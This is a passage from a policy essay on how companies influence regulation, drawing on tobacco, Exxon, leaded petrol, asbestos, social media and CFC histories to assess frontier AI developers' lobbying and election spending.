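Gilens's earlier work had a subtler problem, because it compared income groups only on policies where their support differed by more than ten points. A reader's comment on Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, shows how this can mislead. Suppose politicians give rich and poor equal weight, so that a proposal's chance of passing is the average of the two groups' support. One proposal has the support of 30% of poor people and 70% of rich people, and another has the reverse. Both have a 50% chance of passing. Anyone who looked only at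 these two would see that the proposal more popular with the poor was no more likely to pass, and might conclude that politicians ignore the poor.

In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) found a related distortion in Gilens's real data. The 2014 study used another method, but Enns found that its results depend on an uncheckable assumption about measurement error. He also warned against drawing the opposite conclusion, because the income groups' views are so similar that politicians who listened to only one group would seem to be listening to the others too. When he treated the public as a whole, policy followed both public opinion and business groups. The estimated effect of public opinion was larger (3.11 against 2.37 on his scale), but the difference was not statistically significant.

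The claim that ordinary people have no influence on policy has therefore not held up well. But none of this work covers the very rich. In 2022 a family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Gelman finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between that income and the top, and Enns agrees. The founders and main investors of frontier AI developers are far richer than a family at the 90th percentile.

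Policy is also hard to change. Gilens and Page found that even changes with 80% public support were adopted only about 43% of the time. In the 185 disagreements, the proposal failed 125 times. The count covers only proposals prominent enough for a pollster to ask about, so it leaves out any that no politician took up. This favours a company that wants to continue a legal activity, because it can carry on unless the law changes.

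### When voters are not watching

Companies tend to do best on issues that few voters follow. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Voters can pay attention to only a few issues at a time. Governments often leave the details of the rest to committees of experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned or owe their seats to them. Once voters start to care about an issue, a politician who sides with business risks losing an election.

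The political scientist Mark Smith studied over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, had taken a position. According to American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Issues that unite all of business are often ones that voters notice.

Large majorities favor caution on AI, but very few voters treat it as a priority. Suppose most of a senator's voters want slower AI development, but only one in a hundred would change their vote over it. If an industry group will spend millions of dollars to defeat her for supporting a slowdown, she may lose more votes by siding with the majority than by ignoring it.

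A scandal can change this quickly. In the interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026), Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee argued that scandals can mobilise enough people to overcome business power. One of their cases is Volkswagen, which fitted its diesel cars with devices to cheat emissions tests. The discovery in 2015 led to billions in fines, criminal prosecutions and closer scrutiny of emissions rules, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. An AI accident with identifiable victims might have a similar effect. But people forget the scandals that changed nothing, so the famous ones are a poor guide to how often scandals change the law.

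In a later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) added that public attention restrains business only when people get the same news. He also saw a chance for governments to act when companies disagree. After the financial crisis, for example, British banks stopped defending their common interests once reform was clearly coming, and each lobbied over its own problems.

### The power to invest elsewhere

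A government may hold back from regulating companies even without lobbying. Companies decide where to build and whom to hire, and voters tend to punish politicians when jobs disappear, so a minister considering a new rule has to consider whether it will drive investment away. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business in 1977, and *Politics is no Match for Business* uses Tesla's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, where it built a car factory, as a recent illustration. Good Authority, a political science site, points out that limiting campaign donations would not remove this power, because it comes from companies' freedom to choose where to invest.

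A company has more power over a government when it can easily leave. In the 2008 banking crisis, US Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson wanted all the big banks to accept government capital, including healthy ones. When the head of Wells Fargo objected, Paulson warned him that his regulator would declare the bank short of capital the next day. Wells Fargo needed the American market and gave in. British officials wanted HSBC to join a similar scheme, but HSBC had large deposits abroad and refused.

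In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days, he said it had no plans to leave. Smaller countries have more to fear from such a threat. Ireland built its economy around American technology companies, and Culpepper notes that every Irish government has had to consider what those companies want. But the companies also came to depend on Ireland's tax policies and its support in European negotiations.

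Frontier AI developers would find it much harder to leave the United States, where they have most of their staff, investors and data centres. On Lindblom's reasoning, the US government should therefore have more power over them than the Irish government does. But that power is weakened by politicians' fear that China would gain from a slowdown even if no American company moved there. It is also weakened by how much the large technology companies are spending on AI, because a law that cut this investment sharply could cause a recession before the next election. Few voters would give politicians credit for reducing the chance of a disaster that might never have happened.

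### How the tobacco industry bought time

An industry that cannot persuade people that its product is safe can still persuade them that nobody knows yet. In late 1953, newspapers reported that tar from cigarette smoke had caused tumours on the skin of mice. That December, the heads of several American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), they decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly.

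The tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and on 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, called people's health their paramount responsibility, and promised to pay for research. The committee they set up funded real science, but much of it looked at other possible causes of disease, such as heredity.

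Calling for more research was a cleverer strategy than denying that cigarettes were harmful, because a company could repeat the call after each new study instead of having to defend its denial. It also gave reporters a second side to quote, legislators a respectable reason to wait, and smokers who wanted to keep smoking a respectable reason not to quit yet.

For more than forty years, no tobacco company paid damages to a smoker. Then lawsuits and a leak revealed what the companies had known. A paralegal copied thousands of pages of documents from Brown & Williamson, the maker of Kool cigarettes, which became public in 1994. Minnesota's lawsuit, which the companies settled in 1998, forced them to release tens of millions more pages.

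In early 1953, months before the Plaza meeting, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the research for his employer and found that the clinical evidence tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". The same company described its strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades. She could not order them to give up their past profits because an appeals court had already ruled that out.

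It is hard to say how long the campaign delayed legislation. Congress first required a health warning on cigarette packets in 1965, when smoking per person had only just begun to fall. Addiction, tax revenue and the votes of tobacco-growing states would have slowed legislation in any case. The 1965 law also helped the companies by barring states from requiring their own health warnings on the packets.

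### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Internal documents can show whether an industry believed the doubts it expressed in public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compares Exxon scientists' forecasts of global temperature with the warming that followed. The scientists reported these forecasts between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and scientific papers.

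Between 63% and 83% of Exxon's forecasts were accurate, depending on whether the comparison allowed for differences between assumed and actual carbon dioxide levels. On average, the company's scientists predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as independent researchers did. Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match. Exxon's forecasts averaged 72%, while the well-known forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

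In public, Exxon stressed the uncertainty of climate science. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing in 1997 that the case for global warming was far from airtight, and an advertisement in 2000 was titled "Unsettled Science". ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone. The accurate forecasts show what its scientists understood. Raymond may have trusted other advisers, though he almost certainly had access to the company's own research.

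Exxon's scientists published some of their work, and university and government scientists were making similar forecasts. DuPont delayed regulation of PFOA by withholding its evidence, but Exxon and the tobacco companies could cast doubt on public evidence.

Doubt about climate science was only one obstacle to climate policy. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries such as China. A senator could accept all of Exxon's forecasts and still vote that way, just as a politician today can accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose their country slowing down alone.

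### Twenty-seven patterns in the news

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to control. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory, wrote that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry". Frontier AI has all three features that, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), make an industry more prone to capture: its technology changes quickly, its companies know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

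*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 methods that AI companies use to influence regulation, including lobbying, private meetings, sponsoring research, and threatening a government with the loss of investment. Two researchers read each of 100 news articles and marked any of these methods they found. They recorded 249 instances, most often attempts to shape public debate, followed by breaking or stretching existing laws. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, just ahead of complaints about red tape.

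The researchers found ten cases in which people moved between government and industry. In four of these, officials held stakes in companies while in office. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI developer Mistral.

The totals are much weaker evidence of how common such influence is. The researchers drew 25 of the 100 articles from a set they had collected because the stories concerned capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those but in only 3% of the other 75, which came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Reporters rarely see lobbying, so the true figure could be higher than either. The two readers first chose exactly the same labels for only 21 articles and had no labels in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

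The definition is also very broad. Copying books without permission may break copyright law, but it is not the same as controlling lawmakers. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure whether any of the methods changed a law. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, said that they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The study is therefore best used to decide where to look for capture.

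### Lobbying and election money

American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, though this covers everything it lobbies on, including social media. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Anthropic had spent less than $1 million the year before. These companies spend billions on computing, so the cost of lobbying is unlikely to deter any of them.

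Election spending is much larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund, Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules. The fund said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds to influence state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

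Such a fund can deter legislators without changing anyone's mind about AI. It can attack a candidate over crime or taxes, and if she loses, other legislators will notice which bill she sponsored. The effect is hard to measure because it consists mostly of bills that nobody introduces. Donors also tend to give to candidates who already agree with them, so a legislator who votes the industry's way after a donation might have done so anyway.

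### Attempts to block state laws

States can act when Congress does not, and several have passed AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules. A single federal standard would have addressed this reasonable concern, but the bill did not include one. State officials from both parties objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

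Later that year, Republican leaders in Congress tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill and failed again. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this was not the ban on state regulation that Birhane and colleagues describe. The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may still discourage states from passing AI laws.

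These events fit Culpepper's argument fairly well. The industry's side lost badly when senators had to vote in public on a measure that had become controversial, and its next success came through an order that needed no vote. But governors and state attorneys general were defending their own powers as well as responding to voters, so the 99–1 vote is an imperfect measure of public opinion's influence.

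### Are the warnings a strategy?

Several AI leaders have played up the dangers of their products, whereas tobacco and oil companies played them down. Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks this is a new way to reach the same goal. In early 2023, European politicians were drafting rules on present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He argues that talk of human extinction made those harms look small and suggested that only the companies could control what they were building.

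Kayser-Bril points to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on new models. Elon Musk signed it and went on to build a new AI company. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had helped to write. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

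This shows that the warnings may have been useful to the companies, but not that their leaders invented or exaggerated them for that purpose. The case against the tobacco companies became overwhelming when documents showed that people inside them privately believed something different from what the companies told the public. Kayser-Bril cites no such documents about AI. One private message, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, suggests instead that Altman's private views were consistent with his public warnings. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. This is imperfect evidence, since Altman wanted Musk's support and knew that Musk feared AI.

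There are other reasons to think many of the warnings are sincere. Altman and Shane Legg voiced their fears before they had products to protect. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Warnings also give legislators a reason to regulate and may put off customers, so a company that wanted to avoid regulation would not normally announce that its product might kill everyone.

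Arguments about a company's motives can become impossible to test. Birhane and colleagues count playing down risks as a method of capture, while Kayser-Bril counts stressing them as one. If both are right, almost anything a company says about risk can be used as evidence against it. What the company does about a particular rule is better evidence of its motives.

The companies differ on that test. Anthropic has paid to help elect supporters of regulation. That is hard to explain as a plan to avoid all rules, though Anthropic might gain from rules that it already follows and its rivals do not. Brockman has backed the opposing fund. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he favored creating an agency to license the most powerful AI models. Two years later, when another Senate committee asked him about a European-style system requiring companies to get government approval in advance,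 he said it would be "disastrous".

Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have objected only to a badly designed system. He may also have been sincere about the danger both times but less willing to accept a limit once it looked like a real burden.

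## How long have other industries carried on after the harm was known?

American oil companies sold leaded petrol for about sixty years after scientists first warned its makers that it could poison people. Asbestos companies carried on for about as long. Social media companies face similar accusations over their effects on teenagers. The largest of them agreed to major changes five years after the first damaging leak. All three industries made money throughout, so profit alone can't explain why some changed sooner than others.

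### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, Thomas Midgley's laboratory at General Motors (GM) found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which the fuel burns unevenly and wastes power. A penny's worth treated a gallon of petrol. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), Midgley calculated in March 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

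By then several scientists had warned Midgley and his boss, Charles Kettering. One of them, Charles Kraus, had worked with the chemical for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service also asked whether it might endanger public health. Midgley replied in December 1922 that the company had considered this very seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale two months later. DuPont made the additive and owned part of GM, and its president told his technical director in 1923 that "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition".

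The public learned of the danger in October 1924, when workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within a week. Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts at least 17 deaths among refinery workers, and about 124 articles in New York's daily newspapers between 1924 and 1926. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. Midgley called a press conference, poured the additive over his hands and breathed its fumes for a minute.

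*Making Sense of the Death Race* counts Midgley among the inventors who deluded themselves, because he gave himself lead poisoning with a product he called safe. This is only partly convincing. He had taken time off to recover in early 1923, so he knew the concentrated additive was dangerous. He may still have believed that the diluted fuel was safe for the public, since nobody had properly studied whether it was.

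At a government conference in May 1925, the companies argued that nothing else could prevent engine knock. A Standard Oil executive, Frank Howard, compared the lead additive to a gift from heaven. Four months later he wrote privately to Kettering that petrol blended with benzene worked as well or better. Midgley had called alcohol the fuel of the future in a 1922 memo, and about two dozen countries were already using it in petrol. Lead was cheaper than these substitutes, which also had other drawbacks: an alcohol blend needed 10–20% alcohol, and benzene causes leukaemia.

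The conference led to an expert committee, which found "no good grounds" for a ban in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926). The committee had only a few months, and its evidence came from a small number of people with fairly brief exposure. Its estimate of lead in the air relied on a company test suggesting that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. The committee admitted that wider use might prove more dangerous and said that the research must continue.

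For the next forty years, the industry paid for almost all of that research. Most of it came from Robert Kehoe, medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, the company GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. He taught that lead occurred naturally in the body and was harmless below a threshold, which he put at 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood for children. By the 1990s, American health officials worried about any child with more than 10 micrograms per decilitre.

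The public forgot the dispute over leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had predicted in April 1925 that the fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens", as *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts. Kovarik found that when the lawsuits over lead began in 1974, none of the lawyers had heard of the 1920s dispute. In 1984 the New York Times described a ban in Chicago as the first of its kind, although it had reported on the bans of the 1920s.

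### Why lead finally came out of petrol

The geochemist Clair Patterson raised the first serious challenge after he kept finding lead contamination in the samples he was using to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He lost research funding and nearly lost his job, because oil executives among his university's official visitors pressed his dean to let him go.

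Car makers also turned against leaded fuel. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in other exhaust pollutants, and GM planned to achieve it with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so GM now had a reason to want lead-free fuel. It also had little reason to defend lead, because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

New cars with catalytic converters would have removed lead from the air gradually as old cars wore out. The EPA wanted to remove it faster to protect people's health, and gave the work to two young employees, Bridbord and Hanson, because nobody else was available. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009), they recall that a lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a much better-paid job. Industry witnesses said that removing lead from gasoline would endanger as many as 50 refineries. In the end, one small, old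 refinery closed, and its owners blamed the lead rules.

Senior officials told the pair that the rule was politically impossible during the 1973 oil shortage. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then went to court, which ordered the EPA to decide within thirty days. The agency issued the rule that December. Ethyl sued and won before a panel of judges, but the full court upheld the rule in March 1976, holding that the EPA could act before it had proof of actual harm.

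Bridbord and Hanson stress their own rule, but it is hard to separate its effect from the converters'. The rule and the converters together worked very well. The lead content of American petrol fell by more than 98% between 1970 and 1986, and the average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

Poorer countries waited much longer. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, and the last sales for cars ended in Algeria in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announcement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). By then, the delay had nothing to do with doubt about the science. UNEP mentions resistance from oil dealers and lead producers, and Innospec, one of the last makers of the additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing foreign officials to keep buying it.

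### Asbestos

Builders and manufacturers valued asbestos, a group of fibrous minerals, because it doesn't burn. Its dust causes lung scarring (asbestosis), lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that often appears thirty or forty years after exposure. This delay makes it look cheap for companies to carry on, because they would pay any compensation decades later.

A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. In 1924 the pathologist William Cooke reported the death of Nellie Kershaw, a 33-year-old who had spun asbestos in Rochdale and whose employer had refused her compensation. The evidence became hard to dismiss in 1930, when a government survey of 363 British asbestos workers found asbestosis in about a quarter of them and in most of those with twenty years in the trade. Britain introduced dust rules for factories soon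 afterwards, but the rules did not protect the builders and shipyard workers who handled the finished products.

American asbestos companies kept quiet about the harm. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at its larger competitor Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and the lawyer agreed. Their companies and several others then paid for animal experiments on condition that they owned the results. In 1943 the researcher in charge, Leroy Gardner, reported tumours in most of a small group of mice. He thought the finding needed a better experiment, but he died in 1946, and the account of the research that his successors published in 1951 left out the cancer. In 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor advised against telling men that their X-rays showed early signs of disease, as long as they still felt well enough to work.

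Independent scientists eventually found the same things. Richard Doll showed in 1955 that long-serving workers at a British asbestos factory had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, although the company tried to stop him publishing. In 1964 Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, reported 45 deaths from cancer of the lung or its lining among 632 insulation workers, when he would have expected six or seven. Newspapers covered his work widely. Until then, few people outside the industry knew enough to object, and many families bought asbestos products because they feared fire.

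American asbestos use rose for another nine years and peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1973. That year a federal appeals court ruled in favour of the family of Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had died of mesothelioma, because the manufacturers had failed to warn him. Lawyers found Simpson's letters a few years later, and juries who read them were much more willing to punish the companies.

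Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It still had assets of about $2 billion, but it faced some 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more. The court set up a trust to pay the victims, which soon ran short of money and from 1995 paid only 10% of the value of each claim. Johns-Manville was one of the largest companies in the country, yet it could not pay the claims against it in full. It survived by selling fibreglass and other building materials, and Warren Buffett's company bought it in 2001. By 2002 about 730,000 Americans had made asbestos claims, and companies and their insurers had spent about $70 billion on them, according to researchers at RAND.

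These lawsuits, together with limits on workplace dust and new substitutes, nearly ended the use of asbestos in the United States without a general ban. By 1990 the country used about a twentieth as much as in 1973. The EPA ordered a ban on most uses in 1989, but a court overturned most of it two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that milder rules would fail. In March 2024 the EPA banned the last type still in use, giving some companies up to twelve years to comply. Britain banned all types in 1999. Russia and Kazakhstan still mine asbestos, mostly for use in Asia.

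### Social media and young users

In 2020, researchers at Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, which tested what happens when people stop using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings by American school districts described in Carrier Management (2025). The districts accuse Meta of ending the research because it disliked the results. TechSpot reports that some staff compared the company's conduct to that of the tobacco industry. Meta says it ended the study because the methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*.

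The study is weaker evidence than it sounds. People who give up Facebook know they have done so and may report feeling better because they expect to. The study also looked at Facebook users in general, while the main public worry is about teenagers on Instagram. Economists led by Hunt Allcott published a larger experiment in 2020, in which people who left Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier, so Meta was not hiding something unknown to science.

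After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* describes a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies that whistleblowers leaked or courts made public. In one, about 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances every week, according to NYU Stern. This harm is easier to establish than an effect on depression because victims can report it themselves.

Scientists still disagree about whether social media causes depression. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that the harm is large enough to show up across whole populations. A committee of the US National Academies had concluded in 2023 that the research did not support such a claim. By contrast, nobody now seriously doubts that lead and asbestos killed people.

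The public learned of Meta's research in 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. Many young people have since come to dislike products they use every day. *The Case Against Social Media*, from After Babel, cites a Harris poll in which nearly half of Generation Z, those born from the late 1990s on, wished TikTok, X and Snapchat had never existed. Someone who feels this way may still keep an account because all her friends have one. In a Pew survey from late 2024, 48% of American teenagers thought social media was mostly bad for people their age, but only 14% thought it was mostly bad for them.

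Australia acted on such worries quickly. In November 2024, with about three-quarters of Australians in favour in polls, its parliament voted to bar under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms. The law took effect in December 2025. In the United States, a bill to protect children online passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In March 2026, however, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta has appealed. The same week as that verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about child sexual exploitation on its platforms (CGTN, 2026).

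That August, a week into another trial, Meta settled with nearly every American state. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the company must limit under-18s to two hours a day and block their use between midnight and 6am, unless a parent lifts the limits. It must also check users' ages and give an independent auditor wide access to information. A federal judge has since approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

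*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the payment of up to $17 billion equals about a month of revenue. Most of that revenue comes from adults, however. Harvard researchers estimated that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in 2022. Spread over ten years, the full payment would equal about a third of that amount each year. The time limits may cost Meta more than the payment.

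Meta also tried to bind its competitors. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and paying the same amount between them. If rivals accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour. Its chief legal officer said that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us", according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). A company in a race should want these terms, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok, but a company that wanted its rivals to share the blame would also ask for them.

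Lawsuits against social media companies continue. In October 2026, Meta settled with two teenagers whose case was about to serve as a test for thousands of others, leaving Snapchat's owner as the only defendant before the jury, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). It is too early to know whether the changes to Instagram help teenagers.

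### Measuring the delay

Neither the start nor the end of a delay is obvious. In the table below, a delay starts in the year by which a company had a specific warning about its own product from someone qualified to give it. It ends in the year when nearly all of the hazard had gone from the United States. The table also shows roughly when the danger became widely known, because people cannot object to something they have never heard of.

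| Case | Credible warning | Widely known | Nearly gone | Years from warning | Years from wide knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1924, then about 1970 | 1986 | 64 | 16, from 1970 |
| Asbestos | 1930 | 1964 | about 1990 | 60 | 26 |
| PFOA | about 1961 | 2003 | 2013 | 52 | 10 |
| Tobacco | 1953 | 1953 | not yet | 73 so far | 73 so far |
| Fossil fuels | 1977 | 1988 | not yet | 49 so far | 38 so far |
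| Social media | 2020 | 2021 | not yet | 6 so far | 5 so far |

Other reasonable start and end dates change the figures a lot. The delay for leaded petrol is 21 years if it starts with Patterson's paper of 1965, or 99 years if it ends with the last sale in Algeria. For PFOA, it is 29 years if it starts with DuPont's 1984 decision. For tobacco, it is 12 years if it ends with the first law on warning labels, although that law did not stop many people from smoking. Starting from the first warning also makes companies look worse than they may have looked at the time. Kraus was right about lead, but a manager in 1922 could not know which of the many worried letters from scientists would turn out to be right.

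Only the years after the danger became widely known can fully meet the definition of corporate momentum. That is ten of 52 years for PFOA and at most 26 of 60 for asbestos. Leaded petrol may also have met the definition briefly in the 1920s, but there are no polls to confirm it. For most of the time in these three cases, the companies did not have to overcome public opposition because they had kept the public from learning enough to oppose them. Disclosure and independent research can remedy that, but they would do little against a company that carries on openly.

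Tobacco and fossil fuels are the best evidence that companies can carry on for decades after the public learns of the harm. Smokers were addicted, and for a long time nothing could replace oil at a similar price. Manufacturers could replace lead, asbestos and PFOA, however, and still sell petrol, insulation or non-stick pans. With so few cases, this pattern is only plausible, but it suggests that companies stop much sooner after the harm becomes public when customers can keep the product they like.

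Frontier AI's dangers have been widely discussed since about 2023, so its developers have spent about three years in the stage that lasted at least ten years in each completed case. That is too short to call them unusually stubborn. But unlike lead, AI improves every few months, so the hazard may grow a great deal in ten years, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

### The cases nobody remembers

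These delays are probably much longer than usual, because historians write about companies that carried on and seldom about those that stopped. Suppose 100 companies learn that a product is dangerous, and 90 withdraw it within two years while the other ten carry on for fifty. The average delay is less than seven years, but someone who studied only those ten would estimate fifty.

3M, which had supplied DuPont with PFOA, announced in 2000 that it would stop making it. DuPont then built its own plant, and is the company people remember for the chemical. A hazard can therefore last a long time even if most companies behave well, as long as one is willing to take over the business.

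Writers on AI policy may pick the same famous examples. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from consumer products and energy, but also includes brief examples of good outcomes. The bias can run the other way too, because the record leaves out delays over any hazards that companies have hidden so well that nobody has discovered them.

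Warnings that turned out to be wrong are also easy to forget, though there may be fewer than one would expect. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms for the European Environment Agency in 2013 and concluded that only four really were false alarms. Many of the rest were real risks or unsettled scientific questions. Their list came from alarms that critics of regulation had complained about, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all warnings are false.

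A fairer study would start from a list of hazards compiled before anyone knew how the companies would respond. The 11,000 reports that companies sent the EPA under its 1991 amnesty might serve as one. A researcher could draw a few hundred at random and check how many of the products they covered were still on sale ten years later.

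## When has opposition stopped a profitable technology?

Opposition has ended or greatly reduced several profitable activities. Factories in rich countries stopped making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, Germany closed all its nuclear reactors, and European farmers grow almost no genetically modified crops. Three large American companies stopped selling facial recognition to the police in 2020, but the police kept buying it from others. Public anger played a part in all four cases, and it had the most effect where somebody with power also gained from stopping or lost little by it.

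### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that don't burn. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research and warned that the industries involved employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

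Companies that bought CFCs began dropping them before Congress acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would take CFCs out of its aerosols. Other companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and in 1978 American regulators banned CFCs as aerosol propellants. Then the public lost interest, and newer studies lowered the predicted ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. DuPont stopped funding research into substitutes. Growing sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam more than made up for the lost aerosol sales.

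British scientists revived the issue in 1985, when they reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's own scientists calculated that rising CFC production would significantly reduce ozone, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also saw a commercial opportunity. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, so CFC prices had not risen in real terms for over a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to take CFCs off the market. Customers could afford the change. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3%.

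In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cut certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* called this "a dramatic reversal", but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had made its choice in 1986. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week, which may be true because the company had already had two years to consider them.

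Conscience probably doesn't explain why DuPont changed its position on CFCs, since it had chosen to go on releasing PFOA only two years earlier. Unlike with PFOA, university and government scientists could study the damage from CFCs themselves. DuPont also hoped to make money by selling replacements for CFCs, while controlling PFOA would only have cost it money.

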